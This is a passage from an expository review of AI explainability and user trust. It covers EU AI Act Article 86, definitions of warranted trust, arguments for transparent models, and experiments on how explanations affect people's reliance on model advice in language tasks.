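Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, published by the AI Act Service Desk, contains a separate right. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* includes employment, education and access to essential services among the high-risk uses. The right could therefore cover an employer's system for ranking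 job applicants, but it probably doesn't cover the website's moderation filter.

Article 86 requires the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the decision procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". To explain the role, an employer might say that the system ranked 500 applications and that a recruiter read only the top 20. This is close to what the UK guidance calls a process explanation, because it describes what the organisation did. Giving the main elements, such as a missing qualification, is an outcome explanation. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the organisation to explain how the model computed the ranking.

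It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the exceptions in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 113* don't include Article 86. But the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as recruitment tools as high-risk. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it may have little effect before then. The Act will generally cover high-risk systems put on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

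Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece published by the research programme AlgoSoc, the equivalent right in the GDPR may therefore limit Article 86's practical impact. Some of the industry specialists Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said unclear requirements made it hard to comply with new regulations such as the AI Act.

### A proposal to grade methods in tiers

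An organisation that has to explain its decisions also needs to know whether its explanation method is good enough. Sanchez and Yu proposed a framework called TRUST, which grades methods on five tiers of evidence:

1. The AI system performs well, the explanation reflects how it decides, and the information is useful to particular people for a particular task.
2. Independent experts can review the explanations efficiently, preferably in blind tests that include false explanations as a control.
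3. Similar inputs get similar explanations, and different groups of people understand them in the same way.
4. The method works across dozens of varied tasks.
5. The explanations lead to new experiments or actions, and the results confirm them.

Sanchez and Yu graded four methods, none of which fully met all five tiers. They gave the highest grades to iterative random forests, which combine many decision trees and have helped biologists find interactions between genes. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five interactions the method suggested. A method for language models did less well when researchers applied it to a classifier of prostate cancer reports. Urologists agreed that the words it highlighted were relevant to the diagnosis, but the parts of the network it identified had no clear clinical meaning.

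The first tier is a useful requirement because it makes developers say whom an explanation is for and what that person will do with it. The grades are weak evidence that the framework works. Yu helped develop all four methods, and iterative random forests inspired the framework's principles, so it isn't surprising that they scored highest.

The order of the tiers also favours scientific discovery over other purposes. Generative causal testing received the highest grade on the fifth tier, even though Sanchez and Yu acknowledge that its summaries can oversimplify or invent what the model responds to. A neuroscientist can catch such an error with a brain scan, but a rejected job applicant may have nothing to check the explanation against.

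## Arguments for choosing a definition when the aim is user trust

Organisations often explain an AI system hoping that people will trust it. Whether an explanation helps depends on what trust means. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues point out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that researchers who give trust as their motive seldom define it.

### Trust in a stated contract

Jacovi and colleagues start from a common definition of trust between people, in which one person believes that another will act in their interest and accepts being vulnerable to what the other does. Trust therefore requires risk. A moderator who already knows what to do with a comment doesn't depend on the filter's advice, so trust isn't involved. Many experiments also lack this risk. Jacovi and colleagues judged that only two or three of the seven ERASER datasets involve both enough reading for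 people to need help and serious enough consequences for a mistake to matter.

"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" defines trust relative to a contract, which is something specific that the user expects the system to do, such as classifying comments correctly, treating dialects equally or keeping messages private. Someone can trust a comment filter to do one of these things and not the others. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it can keep the contract and accept vulnerability to its actions. The goal of trusting is to anticipate that the model will keep the contract when the outcome is uncertain.

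Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, researchers can measure a user's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure the trust again. Suppose a moderator trusts the filter because its control panel looks professional. A developer with the budget for a good panel may well produce a good filter too, so the moderator may never regret this trust. But the trust is unwarranted, because if the filter got worse, the panel would look the same and the moderator would trust the filter as much as before. Distrust is likewise warranted when a model's inability to keep the contract causes it.

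Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, when the user understands how the model actually decides and this matches their idea of how such a decision should be made. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, which the user may know from experience, test results or an expert's opinion. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor for citing respected studies or for having a long record of correct diagnoses.

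### Performance, process and purpose

Research on trust in machines is older than explainable NLP. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed studies of systems such as autopilots and factory controllers. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The two can differ. For example, a moderator may trust a comment filter but not use it because reading the comment is quicker.

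People base their trust in a system on its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works and whether that method suits the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Performance roughly corresponds to extrinsic trust and process to intrinsic trust. Jacovi and colleagues leave purpose out of their model because they count trust in a developer as trust between people. But purpose can matter to users. A moderator could understand a website's filter, see excellent test results and still be wary because the website built it to please advertisers. Lee and See report that trust can be quite stable when it has several bases but fragile when it has only one.

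In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. A moderator using a comment filter has to decide about one comment, while the website's managers have to decide whether to install the filter. These decisions call for different evidence because good and bad filters alike get some comments right and others wrong.

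### Why more trust is not the goal

Lee and See advise developers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They begin with examples of two kinds of failure, which researchers call misuse and disuse. In the example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In the example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the potential benefits.

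An invented example shows how the two can diverge. The moderation filter gives advice on 100 comments, each of which should either stay up or come down. It is right about 80 of them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice the moderator accepts (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong advice the moderator accepts (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| All advice the moderator accepts (of 100) | 74 | 94 |
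| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 74 | 78 |

Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always leads to the correct decision. The explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 74 to 78 because the moderator agrees with the advice more often. Accepting all of the advice would produce 80. The moderator also gets worse at spotting mistakes, accepting 90% of the wrong advice instead of 50%. Without explanations, the acceptance rate is 30 percentage points higher for right advice than for wrong advice, and with them it is only 5 points higher.

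Whether the explanations do more good than harm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. They reduce rejections of right advice from 16 to 4 but increase acceptances of wrong advice from 10 to 18. If accepting wrong advice is *k* times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the total harm changes from 16 + 10*k* to 4 + 18*k*. The explanations therefore do more harm than good when *k* is greater than 1.5.

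The explanations also leave the moderator exposed if the filter gets worse. Suppose new slang means the filter judges only 60 comments in 100 correctly, down from 80, and the moderator keeps accepting the same shares of right and wrong advice. The moderator would then make 68 correct decisions without explanations and only 61 with them. Without explanations, the moderator would accept the filter's advice on 68 comments, down from 74. With them, the number would fall only from 94 to 93. If acceptance is a fair measure of trust, the explanations have produced trust that barely depends on how good the filter is, which makes it largely unwarranted. An attentive moderator might notice the extra mistakes in time, but the explanations would make them harder to notice.

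In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of user studies, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) discuss the common assumption that explanations increase trust. They note that explanations can also reveal errors and so give people a reason not to trust a system. Making users less trusting in general would not help, because they would reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Visser and colleagues suggest treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes that can both be strong, as in the phrase "trust but verify". They acknowledge that researchers have done little to test this idea.

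The difference between trust and warranted trust affects every argument about which definition to choose:

| Choice | Why it should help | Kind of trust the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome explanation | Users can judge each decision by its reasons | Warranted, though one version needs only acceptance |
| Plausibility | People accept systems whose reasons make sense to them | Any |
| Faithful process explanation | Trust should rest on how the model really works | Warranted |
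| Simulatability | The goal of trust is to anticipate the system | Warranted |
| Transparent model | Users don't need a separate explanation that may be wrong | Warranted |
| Trust as part of the definition | A system that nobody trusts goes unused | Any |
| Testing and track record | Reliability can justify trust without an explanation | Warranted |

### Outcome explanation and the single decision

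The main argument for outcome explanation is that users usually encounter a system's decisions one at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose system predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor knows nothing about the model but can use their considerable knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction.

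This argument assumes that the doctor should sometimes reject the prediction, so it is about warranted trust. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept film recommendations. That evidence supports outcome explanation too, but only if the aim is acceptance, because it doesn't show that the recommendations were good.

A serious objection is that reasons for single decisions can hide what a model does overall. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, demonstrated this with a model that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They measured its unfairness as the difference between the shares of men and women for whom it predicted a high income:

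$$\text{unfairness} = \lvert P(\hat{y}=1 \mid \text{man}) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid \text{woman}) \rvert$$

In the group they studied, the difference was 0.13. They then played the part of a dishonest company answering complaints from 2,634 women for whom the model had predicted a low income. For each woman, an algorithm looked for a short list of rules that imitated the model on similar people, while minimising

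$$(1-\beta) \cdot \text{error} + \beta \cdot \text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where *K* is the number of rules, λ is the penalty for each rule and β sets how much fairness counts. The company could use a list only if it gave the woman the same result as the real model. With β at 0.9, the algorithm found a usable list with zero unfairness for every woman. Each of them could have received a simple explanation that matched her result and showed no difference between men and women.

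Hiding the unfairness was harder when a single list had to explain the decisions for everyone. The best list that at least halved the unfairness still had an unfairness of 0.058, and its outputs differed from the real model's about 9% of the time. An explanation of one decision only has to match one output, which leaves much more room to choose a misleading explanation. The experiment used tables of personal data, but the method of searching for an imitator that looks fairer than the real model is not specific to tables.

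Defenders of outcome explanation can reply that the company had to cheat, and that an auditor could catch it by comparing the model's outputs for men and women. That is true, but a woman who saw only her own explanation couldn't make the comparison. The formal definition also permits the trick, because it requires only an imitator and a readable result. Savulescu, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which would justify the action. They argue that post-hoc methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most. If the aim is warranted trust, outcome explanations therefore also need to be faithful.

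### Plausibility and acceptance

Plausible explanations are more directly connected to trust. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter write that such explanations help build trust and rapport between a person and an AI system, but reveal little about how the system decides. In their example, a system predicts rain and gives the explanation that the god of thunder is angry. If the system really based its prediction on this, its designer would urgently need to know, but a user would find a false explanation about air pressure more reassuring.

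The argument for reassurance is that distrust can also do harm. If the filter is right 95% of the time and the moderators ignore it because its explanations look odd, the website loses the benefit, as the paper mills did. The moderators might use it if its explanations were more convincing. Their trust would then be unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because the explanations caused it, but the filter would still be right 95% of the time.

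Explaining a filter to win users' trust works only if someone else has made sure that the filter deserves it, and keeps checking. A convincing explanation would win acceptance for a bad filter just as easily, as when a judge relies on a misleading explanation of a reoffending prediction. People's trust can also respond to features unrelated to quality. Lee and See cite a study in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy and an informal one made it seem less so.

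Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows how an explanation can mislead even when nobody has made it up. Researchers often highlight the parts of an image that a network responded to. For one photograph of a dog, the highlighted areas looked essentially the same whether they were meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the explanation for "husky" would find it convincing and might conclude that the network recognised dogs well. A moderator could make the same mistake on seeing "people ruin" highlighted as the reason to remove a comment, if the same words would be highlighted as the reason to keep it.

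Plausibility can still improve decisions if it happens to correlate with correctness, as in the thought experiment about highlighted punctuation. But in that case the system could show how likely it is to be right instead. The argument for plausibility is therefore strong if the goal is acceptance, but much weaker if the goal is for users to accept the right outputs.

### Faithful process explanation and the lay user

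If trust should follow from trustworthiness, it seems natural to base it on the model's real reasoning, which is the argument for faithful process explanations. These explanations can also help engineers predict how a model will handle new cases, whereas a record of correct decisions covers only cases that have already come up. For example, an engineer who knows that a comment filter reacts to the combination of "people" and "ruin" can work out in advance how it will treat a harmless comment containing both words.

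Most users can't read an explanation of a model's reasoning well enough to judge it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the reasoning and to have an opinion about what good reasoning would look like. A layperson might follow every branch of a small decision tree for an expert medical task and still not know whether the branches made medical sense. A layperson usually couldn't understand or judge the reasoning shown in an attribution graph of a language model.

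One option is to have experts read the explanation and report what they find. A user who relies on their report gains extrinsic trust, which comes from an assessment of the model rather than the user's own understanding of it. This trust can still be warranted if the experts are competent and would have reported a fault.

Another answer is to explain less. A patient doesn't need to understand the studies a doctor cites, only to know that they are respectable and support what the doctor says. Users of AI systems can also have simple, relevant expectations about how a decision should be made. Jacovi and colleagues give the example that a model should not base its decision on the number of commas in a text. Most people who write comments could understand the statement "the filter ignores commas" and agree that it should. If an engineer has checked the statement by changing the commas and inspecting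 the network, it faithfully describes one small part of the process in a way a layperson can use.

A statement that the filter ignores commas supports trust only in that respect, because the filter could still penalise a dialect. A company could also easily publish only the reassuring statements, so someone has to find out what users expect of the system before deciding what to tell them. This argument is of little use to a company that wants trust whether or not its system deserves it, because a faithful explanation can reveal faults and drive users away.

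### Simulatability and anticipation

Simulatability seems to fit Jacovi and colleagues' account best, since they say the goal of trust is to anticipate what a system will do. They even argue that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, rather than believing that it is highly accurate.

For example, suppose a filter is right about 50 of 100 comments, which is no better than tossing a coin. An explanation shows that it is right about 45 of the 50 short comments but only 5 of the 50 long ones. A moderator who knows this can trust the filter's advice on short comments and reverse it on long ones, and will be right about 90 of the 100 comments even though the filter hasn't improved.

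Older research also suggests that predictability matters for trust. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and that people continued to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Even someone who wanted only to preserve trust would therefore have a reason to make a system predictable.

A moderator who needs help judging a comment gains little from knowing how a content filter will classify it. An experiment on simulatability would have to measure how well people predict the model's errors specifically to support warranted trust.

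Jacovi and colleagues raise other problems with simulatability. It concerns individual outputs, so it can't reveal whether a system protects privacy or treats two large groups equally. It also doesn't show that users trust a system, because someone can predict a system perfectly and refuse to use it. Successful predictions may also depend on something that will be missing elsewhere. For example, moderators who predict the filter's decisions from a colour code in its control panel may fail once the website changes the panel. Jacovi and colleagues therefore consider simulatability a useful sign that trust is achieving its goal, but think relying on it alone is dangerous.

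### Rudin's case for transparent models

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can understand directly instead of choosing between kinds of explanation. Rudin reasons that an explanation with perfect fidelity to a black box would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong one time in ten, and the user usually can't tell when. A user who can't trust the explanation can't use it to decide whether to trust the model.

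Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The simple model could have reproduced the scores in a different way, and because the workings of COMPAS are secret, outsiders couldn't settle the question by inspecting them.

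On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information. If clerks entered each item wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake. The COMPAS score also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know that it does. With a readable model, they could see the omission and allow for it.

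The three rules meet both of Jacovi and colleagues' conditions for intrinsic trust, because a judge can follow them and will have views about them. For example, a judge who believes that a court should not treat young men differently from young women would distrust the model for a good reason, which is as useful as trusting it.

It is less clear that this approach works for language. Rudin's evidence that simple models perform as well as complex ones comes mostly from data with meaningful features, such as age and number of offences. Savulescu and colleagues praise understandable models where developers can build them, but say they are difficult to build for text or images. For example, the rule "remove any comment that contains 'ruin'" is easy to understand but would filter comments poorly.

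Rudin replies that a model can be interpretable in different ways and to different degrees, for instance by comparing a new case with known ones. The propaganda detector built on prototypes worked this way and performed as well as an ordinary network, although users could read only its last step. Rudin also proposes a rule that allows for the difficulty by barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers to report how accurate the best interpretable models are. With such a report on the moderation filter, the website would at least know what it was giving up.

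Another objection is that companies have little incentive to build transparent models. These models take more time and expertise to build, and a company can't easily charge for a prediction that anyone can work out from three rules. Some people also worry that users will game a model they can read. Rudin answers that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since anything that improves a credit score should also make someone more creditworthy. This answer is less convincing for moderation, because a writer who learns that the filter looks for "ruin" can type "ru1n" and be just as abusive.

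### Definitions that include trust

Some researchers make trust part of the definition of interpretability. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, define it as how far relevant users can understand a model, "with the goal of increasing users' trust in, and willingness to utilize, the model". They divide interpretability into comprehensibility and trustworthiness. They argue that an accurate and understandable model has limited value if doctors won't use it.

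They put this into practice with a neural network that estimated heart-failure patients' risk of dying within a year. A second system chose what to show doctors about the network, such as its accuracy, a decision tree that approximated it, or how the risk would change if the patient were different. Doctors rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the system learned to choose the sequences of information that produced the highest ratings. Fourteen doctors took part, and 30 computer scientists tried to predict the average doctor's response.

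In Lahav and colleagues' study, the computer scientists expected confidence to be highest when doctors saw everything except the training method, but the doctors gave higher ratings to four other sequences. The longest sequence produced less confidence than shorter ones. The study had too few doctors for statistically significant results, but it gives some reason not to rely on developers' guesses about what users will find helpful.

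A more basic problem is that Lahav and colleagues define trustworthiness as a rating of trust, so the system was rewarded whenever the rating rose, whether or not the network deserved it. Letting doctors change a patient's details and see how the predicted risk changed had a large effect on their confidence. Telling them whether the patient had survived added only a little, although this is direct evidence of whether the network was right. A system trained on such ratings would learn to favour showing the interactive display over reporting whether patients survived.

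A definition of interpretability that includes trust also gives the wrong result when an explanation exposes a fault. The LIME explanation of the newsgroup classifier was easy to understand and gave people good reason to stop trusting the classifier, so under this definition it made the classifier less interpretable. Lahav and colleagues could avoid this by scoring how much more confidence doctors had in correct predictions than in incorrect ones. This would be closer to measuring warranted trust, but a low score could mean either that the doctors didn't understand the network or that they understood it and had no way to judge it. Keeping comprehensibility and trust separate makes it possible to distinguish these cases.

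### Testing and track record

The last option is to ask whether trust needs interpretability at all. Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that interpretability is often only a means to another end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If there are other ways to reach that end, treating a lack of interpretability as the problem means "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself". Krishnan also doubts that the concept is precise enough to guide anyone. One reason, according to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, is that the causes of an output are not the same as its justification. Describing the paths through a neural network is like answering a question about someone's reasons with "an account of how their neurons are firing".

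*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that interacting with the black box is both. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually learn to trust the device. People who bet on chess trust strong players because of their past results, without being able to follow their thinking. These examples are good evidence that trust can develop without interpretability, but weaker evidence that interaction is always enough, since people can also learn to trust a system that hasn't failed yet.

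Reliabilism, the corresponding position in philosophy, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán defends a version for algorithms, in which believing an output can be justified without seeing inside the algorithm.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on a track record extrinsic, and consider it warranted only if the evaluation is trustworthy. The test cases must resemble those the system will handle, conditions must not change much afterwards, and the score must measure whether the system upholds the contract in question. A filter's 95% overall accuracy does not show that it treats dialects equally. But developers can test for that separately, which would give stronger evidence of equal treatment than any explanation of the filter's decision on a single comment.

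The requirement that test cases resemble real ones is the hardest to meet. The newsgroup classifier passed its test but failed on new web pages. Rudin describes a medical network that used the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. Relying on that word might improve accuracy on test images from the same hospital, but the accuracy could fall as soon as the hospital bought new machines. In both cases, knowing what the model relied on would reveal a weakness that the test score did not show.

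Users also learn more from a track record about the model as a whole than about any one prediction. A moderator who knows that the filter is right 80% of the time still doesn't know which comments it will get wrong. Explanations are one way to find out. The website could also report accuracy separately for insults, sarcasm and quotations, or adjust the filter's probabilities so that it is right nine times out of ten when it reports 0.90.

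Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, makes a similar distinction for medicine. Grote argues that a model's opacity matters because it can make it harder to ensure that the model works on new patients and that doctors make good decisions with it. Explanations, reliabilism and simple models are competing ways to address these two problems, and the best way to ensure that the model works on new patients may not be the best way to support doctors' decisions.

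Krishnan acknowledges that the paper doesn't make "a decisive case" for abandoning interpretability. Explanations can also improve testing. A developer who learned from LIME that a classifier relied on the word "Posting" could delete it from every post and measure how much accuracy fell.

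## Experiments on explanations and user trust in language tasks

Most arguments for preferring one definition of interpretability imply predictions about users. For example, if outcome explanations help people judge individual decisions, a moderator who sees them should reject more of a content filter's mistakes. Researchers test such predictions by giving people a task, such as deciding whether a hotel review is fake, along with a model's advice. Some participants also see an explanation, and the researchers compare how the groups respond to the advice.

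### Rated trust and reliance

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, or observe how they use its advice. The results may differ because reliance depends on more than trust. Visser and colleagues cite research in which operators didn't use an automated system if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. A moderator who rates their trust in a comment filter at 3 out of 5 might therefore follow it on comments in an unfamiliar dialect and ignore it on all the others.

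Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, distinguish two measures of reliance: how often people's final decisions agree with the model, and how often people switch to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Agreement is easier to measure but includes cases where the person would have chosen that answer anyway. With two options, someone who ignores the advice and guesses will still agree with it about half the time. Switching is a stricter test, but researchers have to record each person's initial answer before showing the advice.

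For numerical estimates, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, used a measure called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{initial estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{initial estimate} - \text{AI's estimate}}$$

Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 40% chance that a comment is abusive, the filter's estimate is 80%, and the moderator then settles on 60%. The weight is (40 − 60) / (40 − 80) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the moderator ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely.

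Researchers can tell whether reliance is appropriate only if they report it separately for right and wrong advice. A moderator who goes from accepting 74 of 100 recommendations to accepting 94 may have stopped noticing mistakes.

Trust ratings can mislead for the same reason. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) describes a text classifier that explains each prediction with phrases from the input and from its training data. Fourteen graduate students in computer science looked at 50 excerpts from film reviews and rated, from 1 to 5, how much trust each explanation inspired. The classifier's explanations had a higher average rating than those from two existing methods, and Rajagopal and colleagues presented this as evidence that its explanations improve trust. They didn't test whether the students trusted right predictions more than wrong ones.

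Fifty excerpts would have been too few for that test anyway. The classifier was right about 95% of the time on this kind of text, so it probably got only two or three of the 50 wrong. Suppose it got three wrong, and one method's explanations were rated 4 for every prediction, while another's were rated 4 for the 47 right predictions and 1 for the three wrong ones. The first method would average 4.00 and the second 3.82, so comparing averages would favour the method that hid the mistakes.

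### Highlights

Most of these experiments on highlights date from 2018 to 2022 and used models much weaker than current ones. They are now mainly useful as evidence of how people respond to explanations.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers in groups of 80 to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that crowdworkers had written. Each participant judged 20 of the 320 reviews. The model was right about 87% of the time. It added up a weight for each word, so Lai and Tan could take their explanation directly from the model. Their heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights, without showing whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake".

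| What participants saw besides the review | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The prediction and the heatmap | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding the heatmap to the prediction raised participants' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but they would have scored higher still, at 87%, by accepting every prediction. Zhang and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately and found that the explanations had made people more willing to accept both. Because the model was much better at the task than the participants, accepting more of its predictions was enough to improve their results.

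A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the model is right with probability *p*, and someone accepts a share *t* of its predictions regardless of whether they are right. With only two options, the person's expected accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,t + (1-p)(1-t)$$

With *p* at 0.87, someone who accepts 66% of the predictions will be right 62% of the time, and someone who accepts 80% will be right 72% of the time. Lai and Tan measured almost exactly these accuracies without and with the heatmap. Participants could therefore have improved this much without getting any better at spotting mistakes. If the model were right only half the time, the formula would give an accuracy of 50% for any *t*, so accepting more predictions wouldn't help.

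Participants who saw the heatmap agreed with 78.7% of the predictions and judged 72.5% of the reviews correctly. These published averages imply that they accepted about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan found that people accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones in all five conditions they compared, but the difference was statistically significant in only two, neither of which was the real heatmap.

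Lai and Tan also gave one group a heatmap that shaded the same number of words at random. This group agreed with the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. Agreement was 78.7% with the real heatmap. The content of the real heatmap therefore made some difference, but part of its effect came simply from having words highlighted.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same limitation in a series of earlier studies. Explanations had improved people's decisions in tasks as varied as trivia and predicting loan defaults, but the model alone would have done better. To test whether explanations help people catch mistakes, Bansal and colleagues selected examples on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it would be no better than ignoring it.

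The 1,626 participants classified reviews of beers or books as positive or negative, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require logical reasoning. Some saw only the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words, while for LSAT questions it was a written argument for an answer.

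People with the model's help did better than either people or the model alone on all three tasks. But explanations gave no significant improvement over showing the model's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the net change was small. This result is better evidence about warranted trust than Lai and Tan's, because accepting the model's answers more often could not improve accuracy by itself.

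One possible remedy for overreliance is to show evidence against the prediction too. In a pilot study with 50 people in each group, Bansal and colleagues highlighted words supporting "positive" and words supporting "negative" in different colours. This reduced overreliance, presumably because a reader who sees only the highlighted praise at the start of a review may miss the complaint at the end. But participants made better decisions overall when the highlights supported only the predicted label. In the main study, the researchers tried explaining the alternative only when the model's confidence was low, but this did not significantly improve the final decisions.

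How people use an explanation also depends on what they already know. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, studied Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears word by word and players can answer at any point. A right answer earns ten points and an early wrong answer loses five. A question-answering system gave players different combinations of three aids: its top guesses with scores, highlights on the most important words of the question, and passages from its training data that supported its top guess. The analysis covered 30 trivia enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 crowdworkers, who answered 600.

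Highlights improved the enthusiasts' accuracy most, and supporting passages improved the crowdworkers' accuracy most. The crowdworkers waited much longer than the enthusiasts to answer without these aids, but answered at about the same point with them, although still less accurately. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded from this that novices trusted the system too much. The enthusiasts were better at ignoring bad suggestions but occasionally rejected good ones. On one question, three of them overruled the correct guess, Copernicus, possibly because the supporting passage confused them by mentioning that the preface to his book "was not actually by him".

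Explanations can also make a worse model look better. Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019), in *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, trained two versions of a question-answering system, one clearly better than the other (40 against 23 out of 100 on a standard measure). They selected questions to which both versions gave the same answer. For each version, they listed the five facts that had mattered most according to an explanation method. Then 25 computer science students, researchers and IT professionals chose the list that explained the answer better, without knowing which version each list came from.

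Sydorova and colleagues converted the choices into a score from 0 to 1, with values above 0.5 favouring the better version. The score was 0.386 when the lists came from attention weights, so participants tended to prefer the worse version. It was 0.476 with LIME and 0.524 with a method that deletes one fact at a time. The deletion method's score is weak evidence in its favour, because the method produced identical lists for the two versions in 120 of 200 cases, and participants answered "difficult to say" 73% of the time. Sydorova and colleagues treated the choices as a sign of trust, but asking which list explains an answer better is closer to testing plausibility.

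People may misread even an accurate highlight. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers sentences from reviews, in which a stronger red indicated a word's greater importance to a model. Participants rated the importance of one word in each sentence from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings. The researchers assigned the colours at random, which let them separate the effects of colour and word.

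Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should, but irrelevant features also affected the ratings. People gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and to words that expressed strong feelings. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters. Some participants apparently substituted their own view of what mattered. One gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they were "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important". Word length also affected the ratings in a German study with 25 people and in a study that used a real explanation method. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

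Schuff and colleagues tested understanding rather than trust, but their results make the other experiments harder to interpret. For example, if a filter relied on exclamation marks, a faithful highlight would reveal the fault, but moderators might discount it because punctuation seems unimportant. An experiment would then show no effect on trust, even though the explanation gave moderators a good reason to distrust the filter.

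### Written explanations

Language models usually explain their answers in sentences, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with search engines as fact-checking aids in experiments with 80 crowdworkers. The language model judged whether a claim was true and explained its judgement, while the search engine retrieved relevant passages. Participants relied too much on the language model when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages, especially when a mistake could have serious consequences.

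This is an experiment on reliance, because participants had to decide whether each claim was true. It also suggests why explanations may be a poor safeguard against a model's errors. If a model wrongly labels a claim as true, its explanation will usually support the same wrong conclusion. A retrieved passage lets the reader check the claim against a source that doesn't depend on the model's output.

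The results in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) fit this account. The researchers first asked people to think aloud as they used a language model, and found that explanations, inconsistencies within them, and sources influenced whether people relied on an answer. In further tests, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources, by contrast, increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

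Inconsistencies also reduced overreliance on wrong answers. For example, a moderation model might write that a comment "isn't aimed at anyone" and then that it "attacks a whole group". The contradiction gives a moderator good reason to check the decision, but only if they notice it. If a newer model wrote more consistently without becoming more accurate, users would lose this warning sign.

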